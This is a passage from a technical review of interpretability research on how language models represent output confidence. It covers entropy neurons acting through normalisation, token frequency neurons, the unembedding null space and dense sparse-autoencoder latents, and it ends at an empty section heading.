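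Slight overlaps add up, as in the earlier example with 768 dimensions. With 16,384 random directions of length 1, the squared overlaps of each direction with the others sum to about 16,383/2,304, or 7.1, which leaves it a capacity of about 0.12. Even a perfectly even arrangement would give each feature only 2,304/16,384, or 0.14. To have most of a dimension to itself, confidence needs much smaller overlaps than random directions have:

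| Capacity of the confidence direction | Sum of squared overlaps with the other 16,383 | Typical cosine with each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (random) | 7.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0026 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

A single cosine of 0.0026 or less is also weak evidence, because it occurs by chance about one time in ten. The confidence direction could be made up entirely of content directions and still be nearly orthogonal to each one. If it is the normalised sum of 1,000 orthogonal content directions, its cosine with each is only 0.03, but the squared cosines add up to 1.

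Measuring the total overlap would require a complete list of the model's features, which nobody has. A representative sample could give an estimate but might miss a few features with large overlaps. Researchers usually approximate the list with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Shi and colleagues warn that such a dictionary can score well without containing the model's own features. In one study they cite, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

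One test that doesn't need the list is to measure how much of the variation along confidence's direction entropy accounts for. It should account for most of it if confidence has that direction nearly to itself. A poor fit would count against the prediction, but a good fit is less conclusive because rare features add little variance even when they share the direction. For example, if features have the random directions above, strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, and content features are active on 1% of tokens, confidence would account for about 78% of the variance along its direction even though its capacity is only 0.12.

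| Observation | Bearing on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Confidence can be read accurately from one direction | Shows that the information is there, but not that it has the dimension to itself |
| Cosines near 0.02 with a few content directions | Almost no evidence either way |
| Total overlap with a large, representative set of features is far below that of random directions | Supports near-orthogonality |
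| Total overlap is typical of other features, or a few content features overlap strongly | Contradicts a dedicated dimension |
| Fixing the value along the direction changes entropy but hardly affects which tokens rank highest | Supports a separate role for the direction |
| Fixing it damages predictions about particular content | Suggests that content features share the direction |
| Rare features have equally little overlap with the rest | Contradicts density as the explanation |

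These observations don't show whether training *reserved* the dimension. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from information that some decoder can extract to an account that predicts how the network behaves under new interventions. Even claims at the highest level are about the trained network, not about why training arranged it that way.

One direct test is to train the same architecture at several widths. If interference keeps other features out of the confidence direction, confidence should keep a capacity near 1 in the narrower models, while rare features lose capacity or drop out. If confidence loses capacity at the same rate as the rest, any separation in the wider models probably came from spare dimensions. Varying how much the loss depends on confidence, while leaving the text unchanged, would also separate the effect of importance from the effect of density.

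## Neurons that regulate confidence through normalisation

A few neurons in the last MLP layer of many language models change how confident the output is while hardly affecting which token ranks first. They write to a small set of residual-stream directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so part of the stream seems to be reserved for confidence, much as the toy models predict. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons work and reports a search for them in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters.

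Katz and Belinkov had already noticed these neurons in GPT-2 and guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that raising the neurons' activations changes output entropy more than raising those of other neurons does, and named them entropy neurons. It remained unclear how a neuron could change entropy this much with so little influence on the logits.

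### The mechanism

Each neuron adds a fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. An entropy neuron's output weights are large but point in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. The neuron therefore contributes almost nothing to the logits directly, but it makes the stream longer. Normalisation then shrinks the part of the stream that produces the logits. All the logits shrink by the same factor, so the softmax spreads the probability more evenly and entropy rises.

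Suppose the stream has length $r$ and the neuron adds a component of length $ar$ at right angles to it. The new length is $r\sqrt{1+a^2}$, so normalisation multiplies every logit by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

A component 1.73 times the original length doubles the length of the stream and halves the logits. With only two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the top token has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Halving the logits reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 0.73, but the token still ranks first.

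| Added component, relative to the stream | Logits multiplied by | Gap between the two tokens | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(LayerNorm also adds a learned constant vector after rescaling. That vector's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink, so in GPT-2 the ranking can change slightly. RMSNorm has no such vector.)

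A component as small as 0.1 shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, which helps explain why entropy neurons need large weights. But if the stream already has a component of 1 in that direction, raising it to 1.1 shrinks the logits by another 5%. A neuron with a substantial average activation can therefore raise or lower confidence.

The toy model reads a feature by taking a dot product with its direction, whereas this mechanism depends only on squared length. A component of −1.73 flattens the output just as much as one of +1.73, and any direction that the unembedding ignores works, so the mechanism doesn't require a particular direction for confidence.

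### Where the neurons write

To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights that affect all logits about equally. They multiplied each last-layer neuron's output weights by the unembedding, corrected for the lengths of the vectors, and measured how much the result varied across the vocabulary. If it hardly varies, the neuron raises or lowers all logits by about the same amount, a shift that barely changes the softmax output. GPT-2 Small has a few neurons with very low variation and unusually large weights. Since weight decay penalises large weights, Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons do something useful.

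They then computed the singular value decomposition of the model's unembedding. This splits the stream's 768 dimensions into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the unembedding scales it. Sorted from largest to smallest, the values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form the effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it. A random vector's component in this space would typically be only about an eighth of the vector's length.

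Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the same gap without looking at the weights. They collected GPT-2 Small's logits for many random prompts and found that the logits varied in 757 dimensions instead of 768.

### How much of the effect goes through normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing one neuron's activation at its average over a dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. They measured the resulting change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, first letting LayerNorm recompute its scaling factor and then holding that factor at its original value. The first measurement gives the neuron's total effect and the second its direct effect. Any difference between them comes from rescaling.

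For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The share of the effect that goes through LayerNorm was also highest for the neurons that write mostly to the null space. This is partly true by construction, because a neuron whose output the unembedding maps to zero can affect the logits only through LayerNorm. It is more informative that training produced neurons with large weights in these directions and made their activations depend on the context.

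The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. Rescaling explained about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The account of an orthogonal component that only changes the length is therefore incomplete, since it doesn't explain most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma.

### When the neurons are active

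One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently predicts the wrong continuation after the token "Mes", and the neuron's high activation keeps the loss from spiking. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neuron's effect across many tokens by capping its activation at its average. With the cap, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose, sometimes sharply, where it was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved similarly.

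Repeated text shows how the neurons respond to context. Induction heads are attention heads that detect a repeated passage and predict that it will continue as before. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Entropy fell during the second copy, as expected. Capping neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy made entropy fall further, by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

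Induction heads help drive this response. Neuron 2378 had an average activation of about 9 during the repetition, and disabling the main induction head reduced it to about 4. When Stolfo and colleagues instead replaced that head's output with its average output during repetitions, the activation stayed at about 8. Much of the neuron's response therefore comes from a general signal that text is repeating, rather than from the particular tokens.

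Another entropy neuron, number 2870, is strongly active only over the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is still risky. So several neurons in the last layer respond to different situations, rather than all passing on a single confidence reading, and their outputs add up in the same few directions. The total may well be a dense signal, but the averages over positions and selected examples that Stolfo and colleagues report don't show how dense it is.

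### Token frequency neurons

Other neurons change confidence through the logits themselves. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output is closer to the overall token frequencies of the training text when its entropy is higher. They then looked for last-layer neurons that change how close the output is to those frequencies, and called them token frequency neurons.

These neurons shift each token's logit by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the token's frequency. For example, if one token makes up 1% of the text and another 0.01%, the natural logarithms of their frequencies differ by 4.6. Adding 0.2 times the log frequency to every logit raises the common token's logit by 0.92 relative to the rare one's. Unlike rescaling the logits, this can change which token ranks first.

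To isolate this route, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons with and without holding the logits' component along the frequency direction fixed. Five selected neurons affected the loss much less when that component could not change. The researchers also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies more than these neurons did.

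Raising the activation of Pythia's neuron 417 brings the output closer to the token frequencies by *suppressing* common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain this surprising sign by saying that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. In repeated text, the effect on entropy reversed. Capping this neuron or either of two others raised entropy, so there they were keeping the model confident.

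Token frequency neurons are a problem for the idea that confidence has one protected place in the residual stream. A content feature that raises the logits of common words such as "the" also moves the logits along the frequency direction, so this part of confidence regulation can't be completely separate from content. The "uncertainty vector" in the 768-dimensional model also pushes the output toward token frequencies, so it works more like these neurons than like the entropy neurons.

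### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by rescaling, they should do nothing in a model that doesn't rescale each token's stream. This can be tested on the overconfident GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues, which divide by a fixed average where LayerNorm would divide by each token's own standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation steps one at a time during fine-tuning.

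The same three neurons were the top entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, in the version without LayerNorm, and in a control fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. In the original, mean-ablating all three together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither quantity changed. The control fell in between, so fine-tuning alone had weakened the neurons' effect.

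The result supports the mechanism, but it also shows that little of the model's calibration depends on these three neurons. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top three neurons from the fine-tuned control lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, about 2.785 nats. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%. Baroni and colleagues conclude that disabling the neurons only partly explains the overconfidence.

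(They also describe GPT-2 XL as an exception because ablating its top three neurons made the model *more* confident. The same thing happened in GPT-2 Medium, where entropy fell, so it is unclear how the larger model differs.)

GPT-2 Medium's loss on similar text is about 2.5 nats per token, so the 0.1% change is about 0.0025 nats. A feature active on 1% of tokens would reduce average loss by the same amount if it lowered the loss by a quarter of a nat each time it appeared. By the earlier estimate, ignoring differences in confidence altogether would raise the loss by 0.21 nats per token, over 80 times the change from these three neurons. If dimensions are scarce, the contribution of these neurons is a weak reason to keep content features out of any dimension. Other neurons may contribute more, or partly make up for the missing three, so 0.0025 nats does not measure the value of the whole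 null space.

The null space remained after LayerNorm was removed. It was almost the same size as in the fine-tuned control, and the entropy neurons still had large weights in it. It might therefore exist for some reason other than normalisation. However, GPT-2 Medium trained for only 312 steps, or about 160 million tokens, after its last LayerNorm was removed. That may be too short for other features to move into the unused directions.

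### Newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by selecting last-layer neurons that write mainly to the null space and affect all logits nearly equally. All five models have such neurons, although they make up at most 0.2% of the layer. In Llama-3-8B their weights are smaller than those of other neurons, so entropy neurons don't always have large weights.

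The size of the null space depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| Model | Width of the stream | Source | Directions counted as ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | Carlini and colleagues | 11 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | Stolfo and colleagues | 12 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | Tighidet and colleagues | 40 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | Carlini and colleagues | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | Tighidet and colleagues | 48 |
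| LLaMA2 7B | 4,096 | Stolfo and colleagues | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | Tighidet and colleagues | 96 |

Carlini and colleagues count only the dimensions beyond the largest relative drop, which is meant to mark where numerical error begins. GPT-2 Small is unusual by this measure, because the five other models they tested used all or all but one of their dimensions. The other counts include directions that have a weak but real effect on the logits. For LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues took the weakest 1% of directions. The nearly exact null space of about a dozen dimensions is therefore a finding about GPT-2 Small. Larger models are better described as having directions to which the unembedding responds weakly.

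Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons limit copying from the prompt. Their prompts first state something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. The model can repeat the false statement, answer from memory or do neither. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activations changed which of these it did on 0.1% to 1% of prompts, more than for at least 91 of 100 random sets of neurons in each model. Llama-3-8B switched to the false statement on 6.2% of the prompts where it had done neither, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The study did not measure entropy or how much of the neurons' effect goes through normalisation.

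These changes are small, but pure rescaling can't explain all of them. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked token, which stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number. In a Llama model, which uses RMSNorm, the neurons must therefore also affect the ranking. This effect can be large at unusually high activations. Setting the neurons three standard deviations above their average changed the type of answer on 99.5% of prompts in Llama-3-8B.

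*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. Similar weights alone don't establish this, because unchanged neurons can still have different activations if earlier layers have changed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) repeats the account of Stolfo and colleagues as background but doesn't test the mechanism.

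### What else uses these directions

Directions in an effective null space barely affect the unembedding's output, but attention heads and MLP layers read the stream through their own weights, so other features can use the same directions. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds most weakly in LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. He expected to find global features there, which the model could keep for a long stretch of text without disturbing its next-token predictions. This is close to what toy models predict for confidence.

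He found attention sinks instead. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, even when it has nothing useful to bring in from other positions. Models direct the surplus to the first token. In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector to that token's stream, almost entirely within the weakest 5% of directions. This vector marks the token as a sink until the last few layers erase the vector.

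Cancedda tested how much these directions matter on other tokens by swapping components of the stream between unrelated texts. The swap left the first token unchanged because it has no earlier context. Loss rose sharply when he removed the weakest directions from the first token, but not when he included them in the swap. What other tokens carry in these directions therefore matters much less than the sink signal. It could still include a confidence signal, because the test might miss an effect as small as the 0.1% change in GPT-2 Medium.

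Confidence and the sink signal need not interfere much even if they use the same directions, because the sink signal appears mainly on one token per text and the last layers erase it, while the entropy neurons write in the final layer. A subspace of 256 dimensions, 5% of the width of LLaMA2 13B, also has plenty of room for both in orthogonal directions. But the sink signal is rare across tokens and still uses directions with little effect on the logits, so density can't be why it uses them. The signal has to be large without disturbing the prediction, and so does the output of entropy neurons.

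### An explanation that doesn't need superposition

To shrink the logits through normalisation without changing their order, a model has to lengthen the stream in a direction that the unembedding ignores, which is why entropy neurons write there. A random direction would not work. In a 768-dimensional stream, a component 1.73 times the original length has a length of about 24 after normalisation. If the unembedding's columns have length 3, for illustration, that component would typically shift each logit up or down by about 2.6, with the shift varying between tokens. This would swamp the gap of 1 between the two tokens in the example.

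This argument doesn't depend on features competing for dimensions, so it would hold even if the model had more dimensions than features. It also doesn't depend on how often confidence varies. A signal that flattened the output on only one token in a thousand would still need a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero.

Neither explanation accounts for the number of such directions. One direction is enough to change the length of the stream, so a model short of dimensions should not leave a dozen that the unembedding barely uses. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, because it randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so encourages models to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. That version had lower singular values, and the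 gap was largest for the ten or so smallest. Some of the null space may therefore be a by-product of training with dropout that entropy neurons use.

Both explanations could be partly right. Normalisation could explain why the unembedding ignores these directions, and interference could explain why content features stay out of them, if they do. Interference would matter most in the directions that the entropy neurons use. Suppose the content of the stream has length 1 and the entropy neurons have added a component of length 1.73, so that the logits are at half their original size. A content feature that adds 0.1 in the same direction as that component would shrink the logits to 0.48 of their original size, while one that adds 0.1 in another ignored direction would only shrink them to 0.499.

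The superposition account therefore predicts that content features overlap less with the entropy neurons' directions than with other directions that the unembedding ignores equally. If they overlap equally with both, the need for a direction outside the logits is enough to explain the entropy neurons' directions. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Baroni and colleagues measured this overlap. Some autoencoder latents align with the null space, but that doesn't show how many other features have components there.

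Training models from scratch without normalisation would better distinguish the explanations. If entropy neurons exist only to control rescaling, these models should never develop large weights in directions that the unembedding ignores. If being dense and important is enough for a signal to get its own dimension, confidence should still have a direction with little overlap, although the model would have to use it differently. Baroni and colleagues mention small language models that Nabeshima trained without normalisation, which could be used for this test. Training with and without dropout at several widths would also help, because competition for dimensions should shrink an unnecessarily large null space in narrow models.

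## Always-active directions found by sparse autoencoders

Unlike the searches for entropy neurons, a search with sparse autoencoders doesn't start from a particular property. If confidence has its own direction in the residual stream, such a search might find it among other dense signals.

To rebuild a residual-stream vector $x$ from a few entries of its dictionary of directions, a sparse autoencoder computes

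$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents. When latent $i$ is active, it adds $f_i$ times column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero and leaves the rest positive. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps the $k$ largest values, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps every value above a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, plus a penalty for each active latent in JumpReLU autoencoders.

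Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features matter on any given token. An always-active signal breaks that assumption and uses part of the sparsity budget on every token. Latents can't be negative, so a signal that moves above and below its average needs two of them. When several signals are always active, sparsity does little to identify the right directions, so the rotation ambiguity of toy networks with many dense features applies here too.

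Sparse autoencoders still regularly learn dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain why the usual penalty allows this. Averaged over tokens, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' activation densities, so a latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. If the dense latent improves the reconstruction enough, training keeps it and makes other latents active less often. TopK autoencoders fix the number of active latents, and they also don't penalize a latent for being active often.

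### Signal or artefact

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents of several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders differed in size and training, but the same latents kept coming back:

| Share of tokens on which it is active | Pattern |
|---|---|
| about 40% | gets stronger later in the text |
| about 35% | gets stronger earlier in the text, excluding the first token |
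| about 30% | very strong on the first token, weak elsewhere |
| about 20% | strongest on highly repetitive text |

The first-token latent is dense even though fewer than 2% of tokens come first in the 64-token texts that Gao and colleagues used. They suspect that its weak activations on other tokens are just interference with the first-token direction. A dense latent is therefore not always evidence of a dense signal. The repetition latent is interesting because the same model's entropy neurons respond to repeated text, but most of the latent's activations looked unrelated to repetition.

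Some of these latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues couldn't interpret the partners and guessed that they resulted from failed optimisation and only cancelled the denser latent's spurious activations.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure. They worked on the residual stream after layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, just before the unembedding. They zeroed the activations within the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents, then trained a new TopK autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents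 settled within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't make them go away.

If training produced dense latents from any activations, the new autoencoder should have found some in the remaining directions. The density must therefore come from something in the model's own activations, but the experiment doesn't show what that is. Suppose 100 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, all have a component along one direction. At least one of them is active on 63% of tokens, so a latent along that direction could be dense, and removing the direction would remove it. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features like these, but they have no test that distinguishes such a sum from a single dense signal. The prediction about confidence depends on this distinction, because a dense signal has a capacity near 1 only if it is alone in its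 direction, and a sum of sparse features means that many features share the direction.

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's density $p$, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. If the new penalty is $p + p^2/p_0$ with $p_0 = 0.1$, for example, the penalty for a latent active on 1% of tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.011, while the penalty for one active on 50% rises from 0.5 to 3. On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents also tended to be easier to interpret than those of standard JumpReLU autoencoders, when weighted by how often they are active. Interpretability was measured by how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a short written description.

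A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes this penalty, objected that dense latents might be basis directions for dense subspaces. They would then be active often and look uninterpretable, and splitting them up would move the dictionary further from the model's features. Smith and colleagues had raised much the same doubt and replied that it was plausible. (Rajamanoharan is an author of both their post and the paper by Sun and colleagues, which argues against removing dense latents.)

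The slight loss in reconstruction is weak evidence against dense signals, because a latent active on 40% of tokens could be split into ten latents, each active on 4% in different kinds of text, without any change in the model. Written descriptions are also a poor test, because a signal that varies everywhere has no typical examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents active on more than 90% of tokens, including one that is active on over 96% and has an automatic label about climate change. The label must be wrong, but the latent could still encode something that the labelling method can't describe. The removal experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that most of the density has a real source in the model.

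### Two latents for one signed quantity

The opposite partners turned out to be the rule. Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ a score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ stands for a latent's encoder weights and $d$ for its decoder weights. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. (Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found none.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The relation between density and score also held in GPT-2 Small, in another layer of Gemma, and for both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

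The simplest explanation is that such a pair encodes one signed quantity, $q$. For example, the first latent is active with strength 0.8 when $q$ is 0.8, and the second is active with strength 0.5 when $q$ is −0.5. If so, the second latent carries the negative half of the signal, whereas Gao and colleagues had guessed that it was a correction to the first. A latent's density can then understate how dense its signal is, because $q$ may be nonzero on every token while neither latent is active on more than about half of them.

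Dorrell (2026) worked out when an ideal autoencoder should split one quantity between two latents in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The autoencoder has to rebuild a single number, with a penalty on the total strength of its latents. Its bias supplies a baseline, and the latents add to it or subtract from it. Suppose the number is equally often 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a baseline of 0, one latent is enough, but its strengths over the five values add up to 10. With a baseline of 2, two opposite latents are each active on 40% of inputs, and their strengths add up to only 6. The best baseline is the median. If the number equals its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise two opposite latents are optimal, and Dorrell proved that adding more never helps.

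A median splits the data in half, so neither latent in a pair should be active on more than 50% of inputs. Dorrell says this matches the densities in the Gemma autoencoders, but it doesn't match the latents active on over 90% of tokens. The sparsity penalty may explain the difference. One always-active latent and two that take turns both give one active latent per token, so a penalty that only counts active latents favors splitting less.

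An autoencoder pair with opposite directions usually represents one signed quantity. It has only one number to store, so it is compatible with a dedicated dimension. The pair looks just like the antipodal pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but those are examples of superposition because each holds two independent features that interfere whenever both are active.

We can't tell which case we are looking at by counting latents, because one quantity can produce two latents and two features can produce just one. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network with antipodal features and found that a single latent often matched both features of a pair. One such latent was active on every test input for one feature and on none for the other, although its direction lay almost exactly along the second feature's line (absolute cosine 0.9997).

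*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop forerunner of the paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that paired latents are never active together. This is also weaker evidence for one signed quantity than it seems, because two latents that point in opposite directions along the same line, with suitable thresholds, can't be active together whatever the line represents.

Another test is to let latents take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an autoencoder that keeps the values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. Dorrell, crediting Sun and colleagues, reports that dense pairs disappear with this activation function. This fits with each pair representing one signed quantity, which would need only one such latent. But two separate features in opposite directions could also share a latent, one on each side of zero. *AbsTopK* presents this ability to cover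 opposing concepts with one latent as an advantage.

Results with two-sided latents are mixed so far. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that two-sided latents reduced reconstruction error by 30–40% in synthetic tests but increased it on activations from real language and vision models. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the 64 most strongly active latents at several places in two models. In the middle of the residual stream, five of the 64 took both signs in Pythia-1B, and at most one did in SmolLM3-3B. This suggests that quantities with two meaningful ends may be fairly uncommon, though the counts cover only the strongest latents.

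The best evidence that a pair encodes one quantity comes from identifying what it tracks. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes, but the classes cover less than half of them.

### Position and the first principal component

The clearest class of dense latents tracks position. Sun and colleagues measured how far the residual stream extends along each dense latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and correlated this value with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They classified a latent as a position latent if any of these rank correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that track position within sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Line breaks added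 only for formatting have little effect on the paragraph latents, so these latents seem to track actual paragraphs.

Position resembles confidence in the ways that matter for the toy model. It has a value on every token, the value changes, and it is relevant to many predictions. For example, predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model might store position in a consistent direction because it is always relevant. Their argument explains why a position signal is dense, but it doesn't imply that other features avoid its direction. That would require interference to raise the loss enough, which Sun and colleagues didn't measure.

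Latents that track sentences are also hard to tell apart from latents that track paragraphs, because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. A latent that correlates with one usually correlates with the other. Sun and colleagues think some of these latents may mix two related signals.

Another possible explanation for dense latents is that they reconstruct the directions in which activations vary most. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 when they allowed too many active latents. With 512 active at once in a model with 768 dimensions, the autoencoders learned many dense latents and came close to ordinary principal component analysis. In Gemma, this explains few of the dense latents. One antipodal pair consistently matched the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five components.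 Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed the matching pair nor added many others. Sun and colleagues couldn't say what the pair represents.

Some dense latents also point along the autoencoder's decoder bias, the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction. These latents may just adjust the size of a component present on every token, without encoding a specific property of the text. A dense latent therefore may not be a signal that the model needs.

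### A pair that tracks entropy

At layer 25, some dense latents are linked to the unembedding's effective null space. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the weakest effect on the unembedding's output and measured how much of each latent's encoder weights lies in them. The measure was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. The other 0.4%, roughly 65 latents, were unusually dense, with 75% of them active on more than a tenth of tokens. That 75% made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

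A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically score about 0.07, so 0.2 is high. But a score of 0.2 means that roughly a fifth of the latent's length lies in the null space, which is only 4% of its squared length. (The score isn't exactly a share of the length, because the formula as printed adds the ten components with their signs.) A latent can therefore count as aligned with the null space and still overlap substantially with directions that affect the logits.

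To test whether these latents affect confidence, Sun and colleagues selected those that scored above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair. They fixed the residual stream's component along each latent's decoder direction at its value in the decoder bias, which removes variation along that direction, and measured the change in output entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some of the latents changed entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen ones did. Latent 14325 had the largest effect, and removing its direction lowered entropy. The change was much smaller when they held RMSNorm's scaling factor at its original value, as expected if the direction works through normalisation, as the entropy neurons do. Latent 14325 forms a pair with latent 13748, and their combined activation correlates strongly with entropy.

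Of all the dense directions in the study, this pair's direction is the best candidate for a confidence direction. The pair follows entropy from token to token, and changing its direction changes entropy. The autoencoder that found it had no information about entropy in training. But Sun and colleagues report only how entropy changed, not whether the highest-ranked tokens stayed the same, which would help to show whether content features also use this direction.

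Other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest they may carry other signals, such as the marker for attention sinks that Cancedda found in similar directions. These latents mostly promote tokens that hardly occurred in training, so their output gives few clues to what they do.

The final layer has dense signals besides confidence, and some of them directly affect which token comes next. Sun and colleagues found 114 latents there that raise or lower the scores of tokens starting with the same letter. Of these, 21 are dense, about a fifth of all the dense latents in the layer.

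### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some antipodal pairs stay active over long stretches of text but represent different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe one such pair in layer 12. In one text, the first latent is active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first is active on passages about healthcare and the second on passages about a press conference. Within a text, the active latent often changes when the topic does.

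They tested these pairs by steering, or adding a direction to the residual stream while the model writes. They first gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a text and recorded the phrases where each latent was active. They then had Gemma continue the text once without steering, once steered toward the first latent, and once toward the second. Another language model classified each continuation by which latent's phrases it resembled more. For the best pairs, when steering changed the classification, the change was usually in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, this was true of 81.5% of the changes.

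The effect was specific to the text. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge found the match unclear in only 2–5% of cases when it compared the continuation with phrases from the same text. With phrases from other texts, this rose to 53–80%. Sun and colleagues think that the model may use these directions like registers, to keep track of which idea is currently active, but they don't rule out a general property that is too abstract to describe.

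If this interpretation is right, these pairs pose a problem for the prediction that dense signals get their own dimensions. The toy model starts from features with fixed meanings and calculates how much of a dimension each one gets. But the direction here is nearly always in use because many rare topics, such as casinos and press conferences, share it. The sharing causes little interference because the topics occur in different texts, provided that something else in the residual stream indicates what each side of the direction currently represents.

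One could instead count the register as a single dense feature whose value is the current idea's position on a line set by the text. Its capacity could then be near 1 by the toy model's definition, but a later layer couldn't interpret the value from the direction alone. So the fact that a direction is always active doesn't establish that it represents only one property. The entropy pair does appear to represent a single property, since it correlates with the same quantity across texts.

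### From latents to the model's own directions

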